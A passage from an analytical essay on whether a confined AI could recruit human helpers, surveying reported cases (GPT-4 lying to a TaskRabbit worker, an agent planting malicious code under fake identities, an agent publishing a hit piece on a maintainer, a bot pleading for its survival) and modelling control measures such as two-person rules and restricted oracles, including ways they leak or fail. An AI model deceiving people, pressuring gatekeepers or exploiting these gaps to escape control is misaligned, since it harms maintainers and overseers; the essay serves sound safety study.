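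Wales can destroy the AI, as Yudkowsky could with his sledgehammer, but he cannot release it, so the AI gains little by persuading him. Feynman agreed that an AI is easy to confine if the aim is never to let it out. But a useful jail also needs a way to release an AI that deserves to leave, and he asked when the keepers would use it.

In Feynman's story, everyone is very suspicious of the AI, and it gives each visitor something valuable. The first comes out with stock tips that make him a billionaire, and the second with advice that reconciles her with her husband. The third has a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The fourth has spiritual insights that start a mass movement, and the fifth has the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia. The AI always seems nice and never mentions release.

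The visitors then ask for more. The billionaire offers five billion dollars if the keeper lets the AI run a mutual fund. The wife wants it to counsel other couples by telephone, and the mathematician wants to correspond with it. The guru's followers hold a vigil on the keeper's lawn. The pharmacologist asks for a brain scanner, a chemistry lab and patients to treat. Feynman asks whether, if the keeper still refuses, the board of directors, the government and the system administrator who has stolen a backup tape will refuse too.

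### Why the story needs no special persuasion, and where it may fail

Feynman thought an AI might be able to control people's minds, but he left this out of his scenario because some readers doubted it. The wife in the scenario doesn't need to be convinced that good advice is good. The AI also makes no request that could alert its keepers, so a rule that staff must report any talk of release would never apply. The year before, a message on the Extropians list had argued that a democracy could not keep an AI locked up if it begged for freedom. Feynman's AI gets free by letting other people beg on its behalf.

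The story also deals with a gap in the confinement argument, which depends on the AI having a helper *with the right access*. Feynman's visitors have no keys, but they can put pressure on the people who do.

At least one of the gifts is realistic, since people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. A proof also suits a text terminal, because people can check it without trusting its author. The other gifts would be harder to deliver. A sealed AI would know current share prices only if its visitors told it, and a new pill needs years of trials before anyone knows whether it works. Unwanted gifts can also annoy people. In December 2025, AI agents in a public experiment called AI Village sent prominent open-source programmers unrequested "acts of kindness", which Willison described as time-wasting spam.

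The visitors' requests would weaken the AI's confinement to different degrees. The mathematician's letters could pass through the existing terminal, while the mutual fund, the telephone line and the laboratory would all give the AI wider access. The keepers could meet some of the demand by adding terminals, which wouldn't give the AI a new kind of access. At half an hour a visit, one terminal can serve 48 people a day, or about 17,500 a year, and twenty could serve 350,000 a year. More terminals would shorten the queue on the lawn, but they would also give the AI far more readers, any of whom might help it unwittingly.

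The gifts make it harder to justify keeping the AI confined, even if they are no evidence of its intentions. Suppose the keepers think there is a 10% chance that it is hostile. If a hostile AI would give the same gifts while it waited, they have no reason to change that estimate, even after a thousand visits. But each gift raises their estimate of what a free AI could do for them. If they care only about the average outcome, they should release it once 0.9 times the benefit exceeds 0.1 times the harm, or when the benefit is more than a ninth of the harm. They could therefore reasonably free an AI that they trust no more than they did on the first day. If they consider the possible harm unlimited, no gift is big enough to justify release, but then they have no reason to build a way to let the AI out.

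The weakest step is the assumption that public demand would lead to release. Governments often refuse what crowds want, especially when they see a danger. The AI systems that do mathematics in 2026 are not confined in this way, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not a test of whether a grateful public would get a confined one released.

### LaMDA's engineer

Blake Lemoine, the best-known person to have taken an AI's side, did so after becoming convinced that it was sentient. He was an engineer at Google who tested LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, by chatting with it. He told the Washington Post that if he had not known it was a program, he would have thought it was a child of seven or nine who happened to know physics (Fortune, 2022). Google rejected his claim and put him on leave in June 2022 for publishing transcripts of the conversations. It fired him that summer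 (Fortune, 2023).

Lemoine said that LaMDA had asked him to get it a lawyer. In an interview with TechTarget, he denied hiring one himself. He said he had invited a lawyer to his house, the lawyer talked with LaMDA, and LaMDA retained him free of charge. Lemoine added that the matter arose only because Google would not ask for LaMDA's consent to further experiments.

The evidence that LaMDA wanted any of this comes almost entirely from Lemoine. In the published conversation, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, he raised the subject of sentience first, and LaMDA agreed with him. He wrote in a note, included in a reprint by e-flux (2022), that he had edited the text together from several sessions. A model that tends to agree with its user could give such answers without having any aim of its own. But a keeper who mistakes that agreement for a plea may still help the AI as much as if the plea were real.

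Lemoine knew that he was acting for an AI, and he lost his job for it, a much greater loss than anyone suffered in the persuasion trials. Before Google cut off his access, he wrote to about 200 colleagues and asked them to take good care of LaMDA while he was gone. He had brought an outsider to talk with it and had made its words public, but he did not connect it to anything new, and nobody has reported that he could have copied it.

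Brown had predicted in 1998 that an AI might go to court as a slave, and LaMDA's lawyer was a small step in that direction. The news story *Google AI engineer who believes chatbot has become sentient* reports that Lemoine said the lawyer backed off, and that Google denied sending him a warning letter.

Google said at the time that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. If one person in 300 would react as Lemoine did, a team of twenty would have about a 6% chance of including such a person. The rate for a superintelligence could be much higher, since LaMDA was far less capable than the models of 2026. It could also be lower among staff chosen for their caution.

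### Errands for strangers

An AI can get help without anyone's sympathy if it can pay. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, an outside group now called METR tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. According to OpenAI's account, GPT-4 used TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to find someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 answered that it was a person with a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the solution.

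The worker was clearly an unwitting helper. He suspected the truth, asked about it and accepted a false answer. He got the model past a real barrier, but that barrier protected a website and did not confine GPT-4. Because the researchers guided the model and operated the website for it, the test is better evidence about the worker than about what GPT-4 could have done alone.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets an AI with money and an internet connection hire people for physical errands without pretending to be human. The workers know that their client may be a program, but they don't need to know what an errand is for. Some of the early jobs were publicity stunts for AI companies, so people were probably behind much of the demand. Still, people like the stranger who mixes the vials in Yudkowsky's story now advertise their hourly rates. A boxed AI could hire them only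 if someone passed on its messages and money, and that person would already be helping it.

### A grant and a petition

The technology investor Marc Andreessen openly gave money to an AI. In July 2024 he exchanged public messages on X with Truth Terminal, a bot created by the New Zealand researcher Andy Ayrey. The bot posted crude jokes and messages about getting free and paying for its own hardware. Andreessen discussed its plans with it and sent it $50,000 in bitcoin as an unconditional grant.

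Andreessen knew he was dealing with a bot, and the bot had told him what it wanted. But Ayrey controlled the bot's money and could decide what it posted, so in practice the grant went to a person running an experiment. The sum was trivial for Andreessen, who may have paid mostly for the entertainment. Andreessen had no access to the machine or to Ayrey's controls. A sealed AI could attract a donor in the same way if someone published its words, but its keepers would receive the money.

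The users of GPT-4o most resemble the crowd on Feynman's lawn. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Many users had come to rely on GPT-4o's warmth and described losing it as losing a friend. They protested online and threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. In early 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o again. Thousands of people signed petitions, but the company withdrew the model on February 13.

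GPT-4o did not have to ask its users for this help. The first protests began when people could no longer talk to it in ChatGPT. Some later appeals read as if the model had drafted them, but its users had presumably told it to. They knew what they were asking for, and they gave their time and signatures, and in some cases gave up their subscriptions. None of them had access to the model itself, which stayed on computers that OpenAI controlled.

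Two steps of Feynman's story therefore have real counterparts. People who benefited from an AI campaigned for it, and the people in charge gave way. But OpenAI granted only a place on a menu, which it could take back and did six months later. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day by then. Given the size of ChatGPT's audience, that was probably hundreds of thousands of people, and OpenAI removed the model anyway. Nobody has reported that an employee took a copy for them.

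### A maintainer says no

Anyone can read an open-source project's code and propose changes, and its maintainers, who are often volunteers, decide which changes to accept. Like the gatekeeper of a boxed AI, a maintainer reads text from a stranger and chooses whether to let something through. But the maintainer controls what enters the project, and the AI is outside, trying to get its changes accepted.

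The most serious known attempt to deceive one of these people took place in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set AI agents a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Nine of those ten involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

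One Mythos 5 agent mistakenly believed it could reach its target through a real open-source project. It submitted a change containing malicious code and invented identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

The maintainer refused the agent's code after Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, warned him about it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent altered its submission, said the suspicious part was left over from private testing, and kept urging the maintainer to accept the rest. It also used a second account to pose as a satisfied user and vouch for the change. Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI, and he began to doubt himself because two people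 seemed to disagree with him. He then tested the code in an isolated environment, with Claude's help, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer confirmed this too and closed the request for security reasons.

The agent's arguments had some effect on Demir, but he had a way to settle the question without weighing them. A gatekeeper has no such way to test the claim that an AI deserves its freedom. Demir's help also depended on the discussion being public. The agent also sent private messages to the maintainer and another developer. These failed too, but no bystander could have stepped in there. AISI wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people's vigilance.

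The agent had no instructions for or against deceiving people. AISI had deliberately given it internet access and switched off some safeguards, and AISI could not establish when the agent understood that the people were real. The agent was trying to complete its task and showed no sign of wanting to be free. It left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left for them.

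### A public attack, and a maintainer who gave in

In February 2026 another agent tried to shame a software maintainer into accepting its code. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people set up AI agents with their own accounts. It had proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, turned it down because the project required a human to be involved in each contribution and he had written up the task to give new programmers practice. The agent published an article accusing him of prejudice and posted a link to it with the advice "Judge the code, not the coder."

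Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an AI, and he did not give way. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone. The agent published an apology, but the attack had already won it some support. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its article. He thought the article was well made, and that readers could not be expected to check every claim in it.

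It is uncertain whether the agent acted on its own. Its operator later said, anonymously, that they had given it little guidance beyond replies of five to ten words, and had not ordered the article or read it before it appeared. Shambaugh put the chance that the agent wrote it without direction at 75%, that the operator directed it at 20%, and that a human had posed as an AI at 5%. Unless a human was posing as an AI, the operator knowingly kept the agent running for six days after the attack. The operator would then have helped it in an ordinary way, by paying for its computer and not supervising it closely.

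Maintainers sometimes give in. In May 2026 a developer at Fedora, which makes a version of the Linux operating system, discovered that an agent had been using a contributor's accounts to close bug reports and propose fixes. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), an article from the news site LWN, quotes him saying that the agent answered objections with justifications that "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix". The incorrect fix went into the program that installs Fedora. Other projects also accepted some of the agent's changes.

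The installer's maintainers had thought the agent was an eager newcomer. Its replies were a little odd but plausible, and it never ignored their questions. The contributor said that someone had stolen his login details. The developer who investigated found nothing that looked malicious, but he could not tell who had been running the agent or why. One of the maintainers said that a real attack could begin the same way, with a new contributor who slowly earns trust through harmless work.

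The Fedora agent succeeded and the other two failed, although it used neither fake supporters nor public shaming. Demir could show that the code in his case was dangerous, and matplotlib had a rule that made the quality of the code irrelevant. The Fedora maintainer had to judge each answer on its merits, and the agent could produce answers faster than he could deal with them. Volume gave a similar advantage in the persuasion trials.

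### Begging for its life

*An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (Human Resources Director, 2026) describes an agent called Cass, which the mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry built with a software engineer using OpenClaw. They gave it email, social media accounts and a payment card. After Cass set up an online shop for novelty mugs, they told it that they would switch it off and erase its memory if it had not sold one by nine the next morning. Cass wrote to a newspaper's technology editor about its deadline, approached the Science Museum in London and posted appeals online, but sold nothing.

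A mug costs very little, and Cass had told at least the editor that an AI's existence supposedly depended on the sale. But Cass was a stranger to the recipients, and many people ignore unexpected sales messages. Lemoine had talked with LaMDA at length, and GPT-4o's defenders had used it for months. People who already value an AI seem much more likely to act for it than strangers who only hear that it is in danger, and a gatekeeper would at least get to know the AI.

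Cass itself was easier to manipulate. Fry joined a group chat under a false name and told the agent that it could save its memory only by revealing everything it knew. Cass gave up its passwords and then posted them on a public website.

### The helpers on record

| Case | Channel | Did the AI ask? | What people gave | Did they know it was an AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 2022 | Internal chat | For a lawyer, by Lemoine's account | An introduction, publicity and, in the end, a job | Yes |
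| GPT-4, 2023 | Messages on a job site | Yes, with a lie | A solved puzzle | No |
| Truth Terminal, 2024 | Public posts | Yes, for money | $50,000 | Yes |
| GPT-4o, 2025–2026 | ChatGPT | Not on its own initiative | Protests and signatures | Yes |
| Hiring sites, 2026 | Job listings | Yes | Paid errands | Usually |
| Mythos 5, 2026 | Public discussion and email | Yes, under false names | Nothing | No |
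| Matplotlib, 2026 | Code site and blog | Yes | Nothing from the maintainer, sympathy from some readers | Yes |
| Fedora, 2026 | Bug reports and code site | Yes | Acceptance of a faulty change | Not at first |
| Cass, 2026 | Email and social media | Yes | Nothing | Yes, where it said so |

Several kinds of helper have existed. Lemoine and the defenders of GPT-4o acted out of conviction, and Andreessen chose to give money. The TaskRabbit worker and the Fedora maintainer helped without knowing whom they were helping. OpenAI's managers resemble people who have the authority to release an AI and give in to public demand, although they only put a product back on sale.

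There is no public case of a person knowingly letting an AI out of confinement, whether from conviction, for a bribe or under threat. The attack on Shambaugh was a failed attempt at coercion.

That absence is weak evidence that such a person would be hard to find. Of the people in these cases, only OpenAI's managers are known to have controlled anything that confined the AI, and they were responding to their customers. Outside the role-play games, there is effectively no record of an AI asking someone who could release it to do so, so nobody can say how often such a person would agree. The cases are also a poor guide to how common helpers are, because reporters write about an engineer who sacrifices his job for a chatbot and not about the hundreds of colleagues who don't.

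Lemoine had the conviction a knowing accomplice needs but lacked only the access. Feynman's system administrator has both. AI companies have to give some staff that kind of access, and one of those employees could form a belief like Lemoine's as easily as he did.

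## What a recruited insider could do

A system administrator with enough access could copy the AI without anyone else's agreement. Premise 4 of the confinement argument is that a person with the right access can defeat any barrier humans build. This could mean only that each barrier has a person or group who can open it, or it could mean that one person is always enough.

### Someone can open it, but perhaps not alone

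The weaker claim is nearly true by design. Computers break down, so somebody must have access to the machine to replace its parts, and Feynman's useful jail needs a way to release an AI that deserves to leave. Even if the builders welded the room shut, they could open it again.

One recruited insider is not enough where several people must act together. Armed forces have long applied a two-person rule to nuclear weapons, so that nobody is ever alone with one. Cryptography can enforce a similar rule without anyone having to watch. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret, such as the code to a lock, so that any two employees can reconstruct it but one alone learns nothing about it. The secret is the height at which a straight line on a graph crosses the vertical axis, and each employee gets a different point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore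 the secret. But a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height, so an employee with one point knows no more about the secret than an outsider. (Shamir used a finite set of numbers, which makes every height equally likely.) Even a superintelligence with one employee's point would have to guess the secret.

The mathematics protects the code but not the lock, so an engineer who can replace the lock during a repair can open the box alone, regardless of the rule.

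Premise 4 is therefore safest if it claims only that every barrier can be opened by at least one group of people working together. But then premise 3 has to be stronger, because the AI needs help from every member of such a group, not from just anyone.

### Prisoners as clever as their guards

People have a lot of experience confining minds as clever as their own. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread Byzantine Laser started on a forum for the role-playing game Eclipse Phase, Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's objection that prisoners rarely talk their way out. Arenamontanus thought this was because a prison is a system that can punish disloyal guards and check their decisions, and a system can be much harder to convince than a person. Byzantine Laser added that a cell-block guard who wanted to free a prisoner would still have to get him past a guard at the front door, who probably cares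 less about him. A cell-block guard who knows this is less likely to try.

The official figures for England and Wales support the objection, at least at first sight. The Ministry of Justice's *Offender Management Statistics Bulletin, England and Wales* (2026) counted 87,342 prisoners at the end of March 2026. The table shows what the prison and probation service (HMPPS, 2026) recorded over the preceding year, with the nearest equivalent for a boxed AI.

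| Event | Number | Equivalent for a boxed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from inside a closed prison | 0 | Breaking out of the sealed room |
| Escape from an escort | 14 | Getting out during a move or repair |
| Release in error | 192 | Release by an unwitting helper |
| Find of a mobile phone | 11,916 | Wider access |

Escapes from inside these prisons have not exceeded four in any year since 2005. Prisoners in Category A, the highest security category, have escaped only twice in 29 years. If prisoners could easily persuade staff to let them out, these numbers would be much higher.

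The other rows are less reassuring. Staff found roughly one phone for every seven prisoners. The figures don't show how many of these phones came in with staff rather than by another route, but prisons evidently hold people much better than they block communication. A prisoner has to physically leave to escape, while a boxed AI may need only a link to the outside. An AI that obtained the equivalent of a phone would already have escaped, in the sense of gaining wider access.

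Releases in error are also far more common than escapes. HMPPS leaves out any case in which the prisoner or a third party deliberately played a part, so these are mistakes that nobody was trying to cause, and an AI could try to cause them. A single source of confusion can lead many people to make mistakes at once. The previous year's total, including late reports, was 312, and the Ministry of Justice's *Additional data* (2026) links that year's rise to a series of legal and operational changes that prison offices had to handle.

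### How often staff help

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for the share of prison escapes that involve staff. Even the total number of US escapes is uncertain, because no central body collects it. Culp (2005), in *Frequency and Characteristics of Prison Escapes in the United States*, estimated that about 1.4% of American prisoners escaped each year between 1988 and 1998, but 88.5% of the escapes were from minimum-security facilities, where there may be few barriers to escape.

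Specialists agree that staff seldom help prisoners escape. The criminologist Jeff Mellow called it "super rare", according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *An Alabama Correctional Officer Helped a Murder Suspect Escape* (2022). In Sottile's CNN report *Staffing shortages, old facilities, and ‘nothing to lose’* (2025), the researcher Bryce Peterson said that help from friends and family outside is much more common. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *USSC Escape Public Codebook 2023* (2023) covers 1,487 people whom federal courts sentenced for escape offenses between 2017 and 2021. Only 29, or 2%, had helped someone else escape. That count does not separate staff from outsiders, and it leaves out helpers who were never caught.

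But it does happen. In the Alabama case that prompted Mellow's remark, the sheriff said a corrections officer had "willingly" taken part in a murder suspect's escape (Shapiro and Winsor, 2022, *Missing corrections officer 'willingly' participated in inmate's escape, sheriff says*).

### The escape from Clinton

In June 2015 two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from the Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York. A civilian employee of the prison's tailor shop had smuggled in tools for them and promised to drive them away, but she did not come. After a manhunt of about three weeks, officers shot Matt dead and captured Sweat.

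In an inquiry published a year later, New York's inspector general distinguished the "willful, criminal conduct" of the tailor-shop employee from the "reckless actions" of a veteran officer who had also assisted the prisoners (WTSP, 2016). The employee was an accomplice, while the officer seems closer to the engineer with the cable.

Neither of them could have arranged the escape alone, and the plan worked because other people failed to do routine jobs. According to Courthouse News' *Watchdog Slams Officials for NY Prison Escape* (2016), officers at the front gate did not search employees' bags, and the night counts and cell searches were cursory. Sweat worked on the escape route for about 85 nights, and any of the more than 400 bed checks due in that time could have exposed him. Officials also failed to act on documented allegations of an improper relationship between Sweat and the employee.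 WAMC's *IG Report Finds Multiple Failings In Clinton Correctional Prison Break* (2016) adds that the prison supervised her poorly.

The bed checks show that counting safeguards can be misleading. If each of 400 checks had a 1% chance of exposing the work, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would miss it would be 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or less than 2%. The checks were probably not independent, because officers carried them out in the same careless way every night. If a check done that way could not find the work, repeating it added no protection.

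Courthouse News described the escape as the first in Clinton's 150-year history. That record is weaker evidence of security than it sounds, because a prison with a 2% chance of an escape each year would still go 150 years without one about one time in twenty. Problems continued after the inquiry. BTPM (2018) reported that a later investigation had found another improper relationship between an employee and a prisoner at Clinton in 2017, along with lapses at four prisons.

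### Where a boxed AI differs from a prisoner

A boxed AI is in some ways worse off than Matt and Sweat. They did the physical work themselves and needed help mainly to get tools, whereas the AI needs a person for every physical act. It has no friends or family outside to give the most common kind of help, unless someone first lets it make friends. Unlike prison guards, its keepers can also read every word it writes, switch it off for a month, or restore it to an earlier state.

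In other ways the AI has an advantage over a prisoner. It may be far more persuasive, and it may have a cure to offer, while a prisoner has only promises. Most prisoners can also expect to leave legally, which gives them a reason not to risk an escape. Prisons in England and Wales released 14,643 people from sentences in the last three months of 2025. An AI whose keepers never intend to release it doesn't have that reason to wait.

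The consequences of failure differ too. About 91% of American escapees are back in custody within a year, according to a 2024 study led by Peterson, so a prison system can tolerate an occasional escape and learn from it. A program that has copied itself to many machines could be much harder to recapture.

The prison comparison is therefore good evidence that ordinary persuasion rarely defeats a large organization, but much weaker evidence about a superhuman persuader that only needs someone to bring in the equivalent of a phone.

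Decivre, a user of the Eclipse Phase forum, observed that psychologists talk with prisoners all the time but never hold the keys to their cells, and suggested that the people who talk with an AI should likewise be unable to release it. Arenamontanus agreed but pointed out that someone who couldn't release the AI could still run a program for it or build something it had designed.

### A staff of one hundred

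If a barrier takes several people to open, the added security depends on which groups of people can open it. Suppose 100 people work near the AI's box, and over some period the AI has a 1% chance of winning over each of them, independently of the others.

If any one of them can open the box, the chance that it fails is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If any two can open it together, the chance of exactly one recruit no longer counts, so the result is

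1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ − (100 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹) ≈ 26%.

Now suppose that the builders divide the staff into 50 fixed pairs, and that only the two members of a pair can open the box together. The chance that the AI wins over both members of a given pair is 0.01², or one in 10,000. The chance that it does so for at least one pair is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%.

The last two cases both require two people to cooperate, but the case where any two will do is about fifty times as risky as the one with fixed pairs. A hundred people can form 4,950 pairs, and only 50 of those work when the pairs are fixed. A description of a two-person safeguard is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which pairs can act together.

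An AI that could persuade only one person in 100 would still probably get out of a box that any employee could open, if the staff were large enough. But 1% may be much too high, judging by prison officers. HMPPS's *HM Prison and Probation Service workforce quarterly* (2026) reports the equivalent of 21,984 full-time officers in England and Wales. If 1% of them knowingly tried to get a prisoner out each year, there would be about 220 attempts, but escapes from inside the prisons have stayed at four or fewer a year. Even if staff had been behind all four, the rate would be about one officer in 5,500, and the chance that a staff of 100 included such a person would be less than 2%. The true rate of willing officers could be higher, because layers of security may have defeated other attempts.

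The AI's chances also grow over time if its recruits stay recruited. After ten periods, each employee has about a 9.6% chance of being a recruit, and the chance that both members of some fixed pair are recruits rises from 0.5% to 37%. If loyalty instead reset after each period, the chance of this happening at any point in ten periods would be only 5%. Moving people to other work and breaking up old pairs could prevent recruits from accumulating, though a new pairing might bring two existing recruits together.

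These calculations assume that a failed attempt has no consequences for the AI. Suppose instead that it approaches people one at a time, that each approach has a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance of being reported, and that the first report ends its attempts. The AI then has about a 9% chance of winning over one person before it is reported, and about a 0.8% chance of winning over two. Staff who report suspicious conversations may therefore contain the AI better than staff who are merely hard to persuade.

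Somebody has to act on the reports, however, as nobody did at Clinton, and an AI like Feynman's gives its visitors nothing to report.

### When people fail together

An argument that persuades one employee may also persuade many others. Each employee's chance of being recruited would still average 1% if the AI had a 2% chance of finding an argument that persuades each employee with a probability of one half, and otherwise persuaded nobody. In that case, the AI would almost certainly recruit several employees or none.

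A recruit could also win over colleagues. If each person again has an independent 1% chance of being recruited directly, and each recruit has a 10% chance of persuading their partner, the chance that both members of a given pair are recruited is 0.0001 + (2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1), or about 0.2%. This is about 20 times the chance without persuasion. The table compares the three cases.

| How the AI gains recruits | Any one can open | Any two can open | Only 50 fixed pairs can open |
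|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | 26% | 0.5% |
| Through one argument that works on many | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Independently, then through partners | 63% | 30% | 10% |

The shared argument lowers the risk where any one person or any two people can open the box, because the AI's successes cluster together. But it quadruples the risk with fixed pairs. If the staff think alike, a second signature adds almost no protection, because whatever persuades the first person will probably persuade the second. A project that hired 100 people with the same ideas about AI would have this problem, even if those ideas made them very cautious most of the time.

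Recruits who persuade their partners are the greater danger in this example. The AI still succeeds with only one person in a hundred, but a recruit can do things the AI can't, such as vouch for the plan over lunch. Yudkowsky's claim is most plausible here, that one human creates an opening and the AI then widens it. This depends on how much people trust their colleagues, though, and a colleague who hears the proposal may report it.

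Byzantine Laser proposed that people with little or no contact with the AI control the links to the outside world. In the example, only one member of each pair would talk to the AI. To recruit both, the AI would have to persuade that member, who would then have to persuade the other. If these two steps have a 1% and a 10% chance of success, the AI would recruit both members of at least one of 50 pairs about 5% of the time, half the risk when both members talk to it.

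Fixed pairs protect much less against mistakes. In the earlier illustration, each person had a 10% chance of helping the AI unwittingly. If both members of a pair must make the mistake independently, the chance that at least one of 50 pairs does so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. If one member checks a false fault report and the other signs without checking, each pair is no safer than a single person, and the chance is over 99%.

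## Boxes designed so that a helper is of no use

Dividing the keys among the staff limits what any one person the AI recruits can do, but the staff still read whatever the AI writes. Some researchers have instead designed boxes in which the AI cannot ask for help or would gain nothing from it. These designs test premise 2 of the confinement argument, that a box worth having has people who read and act on the AI's text.

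A box with no output would keep the AI from recruiting a helper, but it would have no practical use. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered keeping advanced AI in a simulated world from which no information leaks. He concluded that a completely leakproof system is impossible or at least pointless, because people can't learn anything from the AI without observing it, and observing it lets information out. Designers of a useful box can therefore only choose how much information to let out and under what conditions.

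### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke described a low-bandwidth oracle, an AI that receives a question and a list of permitted answers and can only pick one. The AI would still have an incentive to give an answer that frees it, but the list contains no such answer.

A choice among 1,024 options carries 10 bits of information, because ten yes-or-no questions that each halve the list would single out one option. Someone reading ordinary English takes in that much in under half a second, and 10 bits are too few to convey an argument, a bribe or a threat.

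| Output | Bits | Number of possible outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 2 |
| A whole-number percentage | 6.7 | 101 |
| One item from a list of 1,024 | 10 | 1,024 |
| One item from a list of a million | 20 | 1,000,000 |
| 500 words of English | 3,000 | About 10⁹⁰³ |

A short list also lets people inspect every possible answer before the AI gives one. At a minute each, 1,024 answers take 17 hours to read and a million take about eight years of full-time work, but nobody could read every possible 500-word message.

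Restricting the AI to a short list of answers almost eliminates accomplices who are convinced, bribed or coerced, since the AI has no way to argue, make offers or threaten. It is less effective against unwitting helpers, because the AI might still feign a malfunction. If the AI can choose which of 1,024 seconds to answer in, it can also send another 10 bits to anyone who knows the code, so the builders would have to release answers at fixed times.

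The number of bits in an AI's answer also measures how much the AI can express, but not how much harm can follow. A "yes" is one bit whether the question is about rain or about the safety of switching on an unfamiliar machine. If a person switches on the machine because the AI said "yes", and the machine frees the AI, that person has unknowingly helped it escape.

Linked questions can bring back the danger that a short list of answers removed. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagined builders who trust any message of up to 5 bits but want an answer from 1,024 options. The builders might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Checking both lists would mean reading only 64 answers, but these can combine into 1,024 messages, one of which might lead to release. The first oracle gains nothing from the combination if people can verify and reward its half before they ask for the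 second. But if people can judge only the whole answer, both oracles may do best by producing the dangerous message.

A single oracle could do the same over several questions if it cared about its later rewards. The design therefore depends on the AI caring only about the reward for its next answer, and on the list having no dangerous entry. If the AI did care about later rewards, 300 answers from a list of 1,024 could carry as much information as a 500-word message. Somebody would still have to recognize the message and put it together, so an AI seems more likely to steer people through the ordinary meaning of its answers. For example, it could pick one design out of a million by answering yes or no to twenty comparisons between designs.

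This protection also prevents the AI from explaining itself or suggesting anything nobody has listed, but the AI can still be quite useful. In a 2019 forum post called *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle and gave the example of choosing among a million research projects. People fund the AI's choice and a random project for a year, then reward the AI if its choice did better. The answer is only 20 bits, but people have to pay for a second project and wait a year to find out whether the choice was good.

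Because the AI gets that reward after people have acted, outside events can still matter to it. A commenter on *Contest* imagined an oracle choosing from a list of actions, one of which would stop a hostile AI about to arise elsewhere. The oracle might recommend a different action, expecting the hostile AI to win and give it the maximum reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warned against questions where naming a possibility helps to bring it about, such as which stock will rise.

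*How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* (2022) proposes weighing the scientific value of every bit people read against the risk that the AI uses it to manipulate them. An automatic test that reports a percentage may provide more value per bit than having a researcher read everything the AI writes. For a sufficiently capable AI, the post recommends removing researchers and inspection tools unless the information they provide justifies the risk. It notes that the same number of bits is less dangerous if people have time to check them, and suggests having many experts patiently audit a multiple-choice oracle's answers.

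### Rewards only for answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, can write answers of any length. Usually it gives an answer, receives a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, which is called an erasure. An automatic process then waits for the outcome, compares it with the prediction and rewards the AI for accuracy.

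The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true value of whatever people asked about, and *o* is the AI's answer. *S* is a score that is highest on average when the AI gives its honest expectation, such as −(*F* − *o*)². An AI that persuades a reader gains nothing, because it has already received its zero whenever there is a reader. It does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

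Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicted 6. An oracle optimized only for the accuracy of its public predictions would predict 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, and so raise the profit by three-quarters. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6. Its error on hidden predictions fell to zero, while its published predictions still didn't match the resulting profits. The network was far too simple to manipulate anyone on purpose, so the experiment illustrates the scoring rule but doesn't test it against an AI that could.

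If the scheme works, the AI has no reason to recruit any of its readers, whether as accomplices or as unwitting helpers. It works only under several conditions:

- The AI cares about nothing except this reward and cannot manipulate the automatic scorer.
- Erasure hides the answer completely.
- The question is precise enough for a machine to score. If people ask whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment whenever the answer stays hidden.
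- After an erasure, nobody puts the same question to another oracle. The first oracle would otherwise predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

People who have just lost an answer they wanted will be tempted to break the last rule.

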